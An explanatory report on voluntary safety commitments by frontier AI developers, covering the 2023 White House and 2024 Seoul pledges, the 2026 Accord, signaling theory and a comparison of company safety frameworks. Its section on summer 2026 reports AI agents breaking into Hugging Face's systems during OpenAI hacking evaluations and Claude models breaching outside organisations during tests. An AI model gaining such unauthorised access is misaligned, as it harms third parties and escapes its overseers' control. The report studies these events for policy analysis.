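# Voluntary safety commitments by frontier AI developers: what they tell outsiders and what they show about agreement inside the companies

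## What have frontier AI developers promised, and to whom?

A voluntary safety commitment, or pledge, is a public promise about future conduct that a company makes without being legally required to. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, have made a growing number of pledges since 2023. The best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (with its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Most of the pledges concern severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or acting outside its developer's control. Governments asked for many of the pledges while they were still considering legislation, and companies wrote others on their own initiative.

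People who follow the industry disagree about whether companies face serious consequences for breaking their promises. The Center for AI Safety's article *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* called company safety policies "voluntary and unenforceable" and argued that companies can violate them without serious repercussions. A commenter on the article who had studied self-regulation in other industries objected that a company that abandons a public promise looks untrustworthy to regulators and its own employees, and may face claims for deceptive advertising or misleading shareholders. Outsiders also can't tell from a promise made in a company's name who inside the company supports it, whether the chief executive alone, the board, or the staff who would have to carry it out.

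### What counts as a commitment

A pledge, unlike a statement of belief, is something a company can break. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the interviewer Ezra Klein that if labs cannot make their models safe, "we have to shut the labs down", according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026). This is an opinion about what ought to happen rather than a pledge, because Huang named nothing that Nvidia would do.

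The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 are harder to classify. King Charles III convened AI companies to discuss them, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published them. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, refers to "signatories" and to commitments by developers. Freedom Bunker, however, reports that the companies helped draft the ten principles and agreed to them, but that none formally signed. The aim, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), is "not to prescribe a regulatory system" but to frame values and limits against which people might judge their choices. On that description, the principles are closer to shared beliefs than to a pledge, whether or not the companies signed them.

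Since 2023, some voluntary pledges have become legal duties, which bind a company whether or not it agrees with them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a policy on catastrophic risk, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, and it is not a neutral party because it proposed the idea of such policies in 2023. Developers covered by the law still choose much of what their policies contain.

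A contract needs another party that gives something in return and can sue over a breach. The joint pledges of 2023 and 2024 don't give any government the right to sue.

### Four forms of promise

In a joint pledge to a government, several companies accept the same text, which none of them can rewrite alone, and the government announces it. The White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024 took this form, as did the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), which six companies signed in September 2026.

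A safety framework is a company's own published policy on how it tests models for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. The company addresses its framework to the public and can revise it without outside approval.

Executives can also make promises for their company in an essay, an interview or a post. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on slowing the pace of AI development, and Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with continuing, nearly employee-level access to a company's systems and records. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, then pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*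 (September 2026). Outsiders cannot tell from a pledge like Altman's whether the board or the staff had agreed to it.

A company may also endorse a letter that other people wrote. In "Pacing the Frontier" (the Pacing letter), an open letter of July 2026, employees of AI companies asked the US government to back tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A company that endorses such a letter supports a request to someone else. It commits itself to nothing unless it adds a promise of its own, although it will find it awkward to oppose the request later.

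### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text is in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*. In brief, the companies undertook to:

1. have people inside and outside the company attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), with attention to misuse, societal risks and national security;
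2. work toward sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and from insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or similar means by which users can recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and which uses suit them;
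7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias, discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI systems that help with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and the early detection of cancer.

The commitments vary considerably in how firm they are. An outsider can check whether a company pays people who report flaws, but it is hard to imagine what would count as breaking the eighth commitment.

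Where the July text mentions particular models, it covers only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and it gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of models already released. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), read this to mean that the commitments apply only to the next generation of models. The promises to red-team and to report therefore left out every model then on the market. "Current" is also ambiguous. If it refers to the day of each release rather than to July 2023, a company that trailed its rivals could keep releasing models without these promises ever covering them.

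Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, changes the scope to models more powerful than the most advanced one the company itself has produced. A threshold set at the industry frontier would have been far above the models of a firm such as Adobe or Salesforce, whereas the new wording brought the firm's next major model into scope. The September text is looser in other places. The companies promised to examine the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and they made red-teaming subject to privacy law and their contractual obligations.

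Apple became the sixteenth signatory on 26 July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). xAI never appeared on the list.

Both versions say the companies "intend" the commitments to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. The White House described the commitments as a bridge to government action. The clause has no deadline, and it does not specify a country or a body to decide when a regulation covers enough of the same issues. One company could argue that a state law had released it, while another could argue that only a federal law would.

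### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The 2023 text did not specify what a company should do when a test goes badly. Ee and O'Brien pointed this out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, soon after the July announcement. The companies had promised to red-team their models without explaining how the results would affect a decision to release one. They also had not said when a company should publish a model's weights for anyone to download, a question on which Meta and most of the others disagreed.

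The Frontier AI Safety Commitments deal with the first omission. The British and South Korean governments announced them at the AI Seoul Summit, and the UK government published the text on 21 May 2024 as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each organisation promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, describe the safeguards that would keep risks below those thresholds, and give the steps to follow if a model reached one. The organisations also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risks below the thresholds. This is a pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or deploying a model if stated safeguards are not in place, and the 2023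 text has no equivalent.

The organisations kept considerable discretion. Each sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether the remaining risk is below them. Its approach "may evolve in the future", as long as it publishes the change and the reasons for it. It may also withhold information from the public if disclosure would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society, but it should still share the details with trusted actors such as its home government.

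Sixteen organisations agreed at the start: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. On 7 February 2025 the British government added four more, whom MLex (2025) identified as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. The group is more international than the American list of 2023, with members from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. Ten companies have made both pledges. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks.

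### How a safety framework works

A framework consists mainly of conditional promises that if a model proves capable of a certain kind of harm, the company will have certain safeguards in place. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that could take the place of an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, and so greatly increase the number of people able to make them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a threshold for nearly the same danger. METR's excerpts from that framework show how a test result is supposed to lead to a safeguard.

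OpenAI bases each threshold on a threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to severe harm. An internal body called the Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat model. A model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it helps novices create a known biological or chemical threat meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 did. Novices are people with only a basic technical background in the field.

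OpenAI's staff then test the model and try to bring out everything it can do, since a weak test would underestimate the danger. Developers can, for example, compare the model's answers to questions written by biologists with those of experts, or run an uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps novices with a task. In early 2025, under a previous version of its framework, OpenAI reported that its research tool deep research, tested without its safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. A model on the cusp has not reached High, so the safeguards for that level are not yet compulsory.

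Once a model reaches High, OpenAI must protect it against theft during development and may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. These safeguards include limits on who can use the model and changes to the model itself. A further threshold, "Critical", applies if the model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it could complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even for a model it does not plan to release.

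OpenAI itself has to judge whether the help was "meaningful" and whether the safeguards are sufficient, and it also bears the commercial cost of a strict answer. Other developers set different thresholds, and some have none at which they would stop. Of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey, nine contained conditions for halting deployment and eight contained conditions for halting development. Those counts date from December 2025 and include a version of Anthropic's policy that Anthropic has since replaced.

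### The incidents of summer 2026

Developers had also promised to test their models, and in 2026 some of those tests led to breaches of outside organisations. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes what happened. METR's separate investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured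 tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). In September the signatories of the Accord promised, among other things, internal controls to prevent models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

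### Timeline to December 2026

- **21 July 2023:** Seven companies make the White House commitments.
- **September 2023:** Eight more companies join them. Anthropic publishes the first safety framework.
- **21 May 2024:** Sixteen organisations agree to the Seoul commitments.
- **26 July 2024:** Apple joins the White House commitments.
- **7 February 2025:** The Seoul list grows to twenty.
- **24 February 2026:** Anthropic's rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy takes effect without its earlier pledge to pause, a change that Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).
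- **June 2026:** President Trump orders a voluntary scheme under which the government can examine frontier models before their release, according to Crowell & Moring.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face. AI company employees publish the Pacing letter.
- **12 September 2026:** Amodei publishes his essay, and Anthropic commits itself to embedded evaluators.
- **29 September 2026:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign the Accord, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.
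- **9 November 2026:** Governments and companies sign the Paris Call on AI safety. Developers promise to disclose known risks, admit independent evaluators and build ways to shut models off, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that seven companies took part and that the French communiqué contains no timetable or sanctions.
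- **3 December 2026:** The Accord's signatories agree with the White House on deadlines of 31 December and 31 January. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but knows of no penalty for missing them; for one of them, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies only "will aim" to comply.
- **4 December 2026:** The Ditchley Foundation publishes the Dumfries House Principles, with representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic present, according to AP's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*.

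## When does a promise tell outsiders anything?

A company knows far more than outsiders do about how seriously it takes its own safety promises. Outsiders learn something from a signed promise if careful developers are more likely than careless ones to sign it, or find it easier to make or keep, but not if both would sign the same text equally readily. *Signaling*, an entry on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum LessWrong, similarly defines a signal as an action that is more likely, or easier to take, when the sender's claim is true.

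### Costly signals and cheap talk

The theory comes from the economics of hiring. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked what employers can learn from an applicant's education when they can't see how productive the applicant will be. In *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, a later treatment of the model, education requires more money and effort from one group of applicants than from another.

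Suppose less productive applicants are worth 1 to an employer and more productive ones are worth 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group 0.5. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who gets the education ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 they would get without it. A more productive applicant ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. Only the more productive applicants get educated, so employers are right to pay them more, even if they learned nothing useful in their courses. If education cost both groups 0.5 a unit, everyone would buy it and employers would learn nothing about who was more productive. Similarly, an expensive safety promise is informative only if it costs a careless developer more than a careful one.

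Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) studies messages that the sender loses nothing by sending, which economists call cheap talk. To apply their best-known example to AI, suppose a developer knows how safe its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, while a regulator considers every value equally likely. The regulator wants to give the developer as much freedom as the model's safety warrants, and the developer wants 0.1 more than that. The regulator can't trust a precise figure, because the developer would inflate it. But the developer can still credibly report whether safety is above or below 0.3. The regulator then grants the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.65 for "above" and 0.15 for "below". A developer whose model is at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both, so developers on either side of 0.3 prefer to report truthfully. If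 the developer wants at least 0.25 more freedom than the regulator thinks is warranted, the regulator can't believe even this rough report.

Cheap talk can carry some information when the two sides want nearly the same thing. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, is more pessimistic about AI developers, arguing that explicit statements of ethical commitment cannot on their own signal ethical intent. To do so, they would have to reliably accompany ethical behaviour, and one test she proposes is how hard the signal is to fake. Most developers can publish a list of principles whatever they do afterwards.

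### Four ways to attach a cost

Political scientists applied the theory to governments, which often have reason to bluff. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can make a threat or promise believable. They can tie their hands, for example with a public commitment that voters will punish them for abandoning, or sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops in advance.

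Quek (2020) noticed in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that the two methods differ in whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. Combining these differences gives four possibilities, so Quek added two more methods, instalment costs and reducible costs. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Toner was a member of OpenAI's board at the time.

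| Mechanism | When the company pays | Does the cost depend on what it does later? | A matching AI pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: it pays if it breaks the promise | A public pause commitment |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Securing model weights, once the company has spent the money |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Admitting embedded evaluators |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes: it recovers some of the cost if it keeps the promise | Early investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

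A pause commitment constrains a company to the extent that breaking it would lose the company customers, staff or the goodwill of a government. The company gives up little when it makes the commitment.

Sunk costs are harder to find in pledges. Quek points out that a government that announces a military base sinks the cost only when it builds the base. Similarly, a company that promises to secure its model weights sinks the cost only as it pays for the security. Even then, outsiders may learn little, because a careless company also wants to protect its most valuable property from theft. CSET gives licensing and registration requirements as another example of sunk costs, but obeying a licensing law reveals little about a company's intentions, because careless companies have to obey it too.

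A developer that admits embedded evaluators takes on instalment costs, meaning burdens that continue over time. Its staff have to answer questions month after month, and the evaluators may find something embarrassing. The developer can escape these burdens by sending the evaluators away. Quek writes that instalment costs which the sender can escape may need support from tied hands, meaning a penalty for backing out. Here, that penalty would have to come from the outcry over expelling the evaluators.

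Reducible costs are paid up front and make a promise cheaper to keep. A company that has already paid for research on interpreting its models will spend less to keep a later promise to check them. An escrow would be a clearer example. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider one for governments, in which the United States would put up resources and get them back only if it kept a commitment about how it uses powerful AI. A developer could deposit money with an outside body on the same terms.

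These four types rarely occur alone. A company that hires a large testing team can't recover the cost of recruiting it (a sunk cost), has to keep paying salaries (an instalment cost) and would face awkward questions if it disbanded the team (tied hands). CSET follows the usual definition of a costly signal, a statement or action for which the sender loses something if it backs down. This fits tied hands but not sunk costs, which the sender bears whether or not it backs down.

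Quek also tested whether people find costly signals more believable. In December 2017 he told 1,707 American adults that one country had threatened another with war over a piece of territory. Each participant saw one mechanism at one level of cost, on a scale from 0 to 10, and rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

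| Mechanism | No cost | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Small sunk costs, small penalties for backing down and small instalment costs did not make the threat more believable than no cost. Large sunk costs and large penalties did. Large instalment costs may have helped too, but the difference from no cost could have been chance. Only reducible costs made the threat more believable at both levels. Quek links the weak results for small costs to Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve.

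The experiment provides little direct evidence about AI companies, because it concerned threats of war and measured whether people believed the threats, not whether they were right to. The wording also seems to have affected the answers, since ratings of the four costless threats ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 even though the threats were the same in substance. Still, more than half the participants who saw the costless threat in the sunk-cost experiment thought it credible. Costless statements can persuade people, which gives a company a reason to make them.

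### What outsiders learn when almost everyone signs

Developers give up little by signing most voluntary commitments. An example with invented numbers shows how much an outsider should conclude from such a signature.

Suppose that 40 of every 100 developers are careful, and that 95% of careful developers and 80% of the others sign a given pledge. Then 38 careful developers and 48 others sign, so about 44% of the 86 signatories are careful. An outsider who knows nothing else about a company should raise their estimate that it is careful only from 40% to 44% when it signs.

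Of the 14 developers that refuse, 2 are careful and 12 are not, so a refusal should lower the outsider's estimate that a developer is careful from 40% to about 14%. When nearly everyone signs, outsiders learn more from a refusal than from a signature.

A common result can move the outsider's estimate only a little, while a rare one can move it a long way, because the two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is, must average out to the starting estimate. Here, signing has probability 0.86 and raises the estimate to 44%, while refusing has probability 0.14 and lowers it to 14%. The weighted average, 0.86 × 44% + 0.14 × 14%, is the starting 40%, allowing for rounding. A rare result still has to be more common among one kind of developer than the other to move the estimate. If careful and careless developers both signed with probability 0.95, only 5 in 100 would refuse, but a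 refusal would leave the estimate unchanged.

Outsiders also need to know whether a company that did not sign a pledge refused to, and why. It may not have been invited, or it may have objected to the wording or to the government that proposed the pledge.

In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, took a similar view of the White House commitments. He wrote that people could read them as an effort to achieve good conduct and communicate it, but that they were not yet credible. He cited public distrust of AI and policymakers' strong interest in going further. Neither is conclusive, because the public may distrust AI for reasons unrelated to the pledges, and a policymaker who believed every signatory might still want a law to cover the companies that had not signed.

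### What changes when breaking a promise is expensive

In the first example companies signed with fixed probabilities. A second example, again with invented numbers, shows how their decisions might depend on enforcement.

Signing brings a company a benefit of 10, perhaps through better relations with government. Complying costs a careless company 15 but a careful one only 4, since it would do much of the work anyway. A signatory that ignores the pledge avoids this cost but loses 50 if someone detects the breach. For a voluntary pledge, that loss might come from departing staff, lost contracts or stricter regulation. Each company chooses whatever leaves it best off.

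| Chance of detection | Careful company signs and complies | Careless company signs and complies | Either signs and ignores | Either stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | −5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 10% | 6 | −5 | 5 | 0 |
| 30% | 6 | −5 | −5 | 0 |

At a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 0.10 × 50 = 5. The careless company signs the pledge and ignores it, for a net gain of 5, while the careful company signs and complies. Because both sign, a signature doesn't change an outsider's initial 40% estimate. At a 30% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 15. The careless company would lose 5 by signing, whether or not it complied, so it doesn't sign. Only careful companies sign, so an outsider can take a signature as proof of care, at least in this simplified model.

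The switch comes at a 20% chance of detection, where the expected penalty equals the benefit of signing. Below 8%, the expected penalty is smaller than the 4 that the careful company loses by complying, so even that company would ignore the pledge if it considered only these payoffs. A penalty must be very large to make up for a low chance of detection. At 5%, it would have to exceed 200 to keep the careless company from signing.

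Now suppose that signing is worth 20 instead of 10, and that outsiders detect 40% of breaches. The careless company gets 20 − 15 = 5 if it signs and complies, 20 − 20 = 0 if it signs and ignores the pledge, and 0 if it stays out, so it signs and complies. Outsiders still can't tell a careful company from a careless one, but they can expect both to keep the promise. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, reads Fearon's two mechanisms as creating a commitment (tying hands) and sending a signal (sinking costs). A government that mainly cares what companies do might be satisfied with the commitment. Someone who has to rely on a company in situations the pledge doesn't cover would also want to know whether the company is careful.

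The payoffs from a pledge and the intentions behind it can both change after a company signs. Patell and Guest discuss these problems for a country that might gain overwhelming power through AI. Penalties that look large today might be trivial beside the gains available later, and an aggressive government would have every reason to make sacrifices to reassure others until it was strong enough to stop pretending. Intentions may also shift as leaders leave or change their minds. The same arithmetic applies to companies, although a company remains subject to courts, customers and its government, while such a country may outgrow the reach of other states. If breaking the pledge would bring an additional gain of 30, say because the company could release a leading model months earlier, ignoring it would be worth 10 + 30 − 15 = 25 even at a 30% chance of detection, which is more than the careful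 company gets by complying. A pledge that separated the two kinds of company when they signed it might then restrain neither.

### One pledge, several audiences

Rosenstock asks how the same public signal can mean different things to AI workers, competitors, consumers and regulators. One reason is that each group is trying to find out something different. For example, four outsiders might read a pause commitment in different ways.

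- A regulator wants to know whether it can leave a risk to the company. It may decide that a law is less urgent, or that a law would be easy to pass because the company has already accepted its main requirement.
- A shareholder wants to know what the promise might cost. The company could lose months of sales, although a shareholder who notices that the company sets its own thresholds may conclude that it will never have to pause.
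- A recruit wants to know what the company is like to work for, and may accept a lower salary from an employer that shares their concerns.
- A rival wants to know how fast the company will move. A rival that would like to slow down may find the pledge reassuring, and one that wants to overtake may see an opportunity.

Outsiders' starting beliefs matter as well. Given the signing probabilities in the first example, a recruit who begins 80% confident that a company is careful should move to 83% after a signature and 50% after a refusal. A regulator who begins at 20% should move to 23% after a signature and 6% after a refusal. The two disagree almost as much after a signature as they did before it.

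CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that commercial actors may see costs differently from governments and from companies in other countries. For example, a regulator might assume that a public reprimand would hurt a company whose managers expect customers to forget it within a week.

Different audiences can read a vague commitment differently. A regulator may believe that a pause is certain while a shareholder believes it is very unlikely, and the company doesn't have to correct either of them. A precise public commitment makes this harder, because every audience can read it and compare it with what the company says elsewhere. Still, a misunderstanding doesn't prove that the company meant to mislead. Rosenstock cautions against equating the meaning of a signal with the intention behind it, since the two can differ without any bad faith.

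### Pledges that are useful without being signals

Even a pledge that every developer would sign might help the developers coordinate. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford describes AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma. They would all benefit if they were all careful, but one company can gain a lead by cutting corners while the others are careful.

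If each company does better by cutting corners whatever its rivals do, a pledge alone won't help. But each company may instead prefer to be careful as long as it expects the others to be careful too. In that case, companies need assurance more than punishment, and a joint text can provide it by giving them the same rules and starting date. Rosenstock draws on research in economics and biology suggesting that signals of cooperative intent can stabilise this kind of risky cooperation. Outsiders would have to know which situation the companies are in before crediting a pledge with coordinating them, and the companies have an interest in claiming to be in the second.

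A pledge can also set a public standard. Wildeford notes that when a court decides whether a company was negligent, it often looks at what similar companies do. If developers commonly take a precaution and experts approve of it, a company that leaves it out may be easier to sue, perhaps even if it never signed anything. Legislators can also model laws on these practices. In Wildeford's example, safety practices that airlines adopted voluntarily later became the basis of federal rules. California's Senate Bill 53 has already made writing a safety framework a legal duty.

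All of this can hold even if the signatories are insincere, but the text must be specific enough for a judge or legislator to apply, which rules out the vaguest of the 2023 commitments. A reader of Wildeford's article also worried that pledges could do harm by giving people a false sense of safety. That danger is greatest when outsiders mistake a standard for evidence that companies are meeting it.

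### Why a sincere company might refuse to promise

The signing example rests on the assumption that careful companies are more likely to sign, which may fail if a pledge is firm and the science behind it is new. Wildeford argues that regulators find it hard to write good rules in advance because researchers don't yet understand the harms well and the safeguards are new. A company faces the same difficulty when it makes promises about models it has not built. If it intends to keep its promises, it may decide not to sign, while a company that expects to ignore the pledge has no such reason to hesitate.

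Suppose that careful developers sign a very firm pledge with probability 0.70, while the others still sign with probability 0.80. Then 28 of the 40 careful developers and 48 of the 60 others sign, so a signature lowers the outsider's estimate that a developer is careful from 40% to 37%. The refusers are 12 careful developers and 12 others, so a refusal raises the estimate to 50%. Changing only the probability that careful developers sign has reversed the result of the first example.

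The objection is sound, but a careless company can also use it as an excuse. Outsiders can't tell whether a company refuses to pledge because it expects to learn more or because it expects to break its word. Making the pledge more flexible doesn't solve this by itself, because it also makes pledging easier for a company that never meant to comply.

New knowledge is more likely to justify changing some promises than others. A company may reasonably expect its thresholds for biological risk to change as tests improve. It has less reason to expect that it will learn something that justifies hiding test results from an outside assessor or changing its policy without telling anyone. The Seoul commitments similarly let each company's approach evolve as long as it publishes the changes and its reasons. A developer can keep its thresholds open to revision and still promise firmly to give notice of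 any change. If it refuses to promise even that, scientific caution is a less plausible explanation.

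## How do the developers' commitments differ?

Under the Seoul commitments, each developer writes its own safety framework, so companies that agreed to the same text now promise quite different things. The frameworks cover similar dangers, mainly biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that escapes human control or speeds up AI research. They differ more in what a company must do when a model becomes dangerous, and in whether it must still do so if a rival is less careful.

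### The current texts

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, its fifth version that year. Since the February rewrite, which dropped the earlier promise to pause, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether the benefits justify them. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reported completing one goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal was to develop an in-house method of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters that works at least as well as paying outsiders to find them.

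OpenAI's commitments are less settled. Its *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it doesn't appear to have published a replacement by early December. It was still using the 2025 framework's levels on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model Astra was its first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

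OpenAI has described new practices in separate posts. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. Finding out what OpenAI currently promises means reading such posts alongside the 2025 framework, and it is unclear which prevails where they differ. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 explains how OpenAI meets Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that go beyond those rules.

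Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, dated 17 April. The table below uses the 2025 versions of Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, which either company may have revised since.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta (2025) | xAI (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons; AI with unintended goals in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI self-improvement | Weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; AI with unintended goals and automated AI research | Hacking; chemical and biological weapons | Weapons and hacking; loss of control |
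| What a threshold triggers | Planned safeguards and a published risk analysis | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Safeguards and an internal review | High: no release. Critical: no further development | Test scores that a model must meet for release |
| Is stopping promised? | Only in two situations | Yes, until safeguards are sufficient | General release waits for internal approval (2025 version) | Yes, if Meta can't reduce a Critical risk | Shutdown is an option in an emergency |
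| Does it depend on rivals? | Yes | OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival is careless | It may (2025 version) | Indirectly | No such condition known |
| Who decides? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and a trust | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies | Senior leaders | Staff responsible for particular risks |
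| Who checks? | Outside reviewers of procedure and of some Risk Reports | A board committee, and outside assessors for some work | Outside parties "where required or appropriate" | Mainly Meta | Mainly xAI; staff can report breaches |
| Who can change the text? | The board, after consulting the trust | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic explains its rewritten policy as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore promises to delay development and deployment in only two situations:

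- It has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay as needed until it matches their overall reduction of risk.

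If a competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to match it but not necessarily a delay.

These two situations leave a large gap. If three companies have highly capable models and one can't show that its model is safe, neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no lead and its competitors don't all have strong safety measures. This may be the usual case. Amodei wrote on 30 November that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic doesn't define "soon", but if it means within a year, the first situation will rarely arise.

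The term "highly capable" is also narrow, covering only models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon, but couldn't automate AI research, would not trigger either promise to delay. Anthropic does promise other safeguards for such a model. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April, on the page that records changes to the policy, that it also remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

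OpenAI's default is the opposite. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company requires safeguards whatever its rivals do, but may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided overall risk does not increase. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would publicly acknowledge any such adjustment.

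When nobody knows much about a rival's safeguards, Anthropic may continue because it lacks the strong evidence that would oblige it to delay, while OpenAI's original requirements stand because it lacks evidence that the rival has been careless. OpenAI's promise is firmer in that case, but a careless release by a single competitor could be enough to loosen it. OpenAI could then argue that the rival had already created the danger and that its own model added little.

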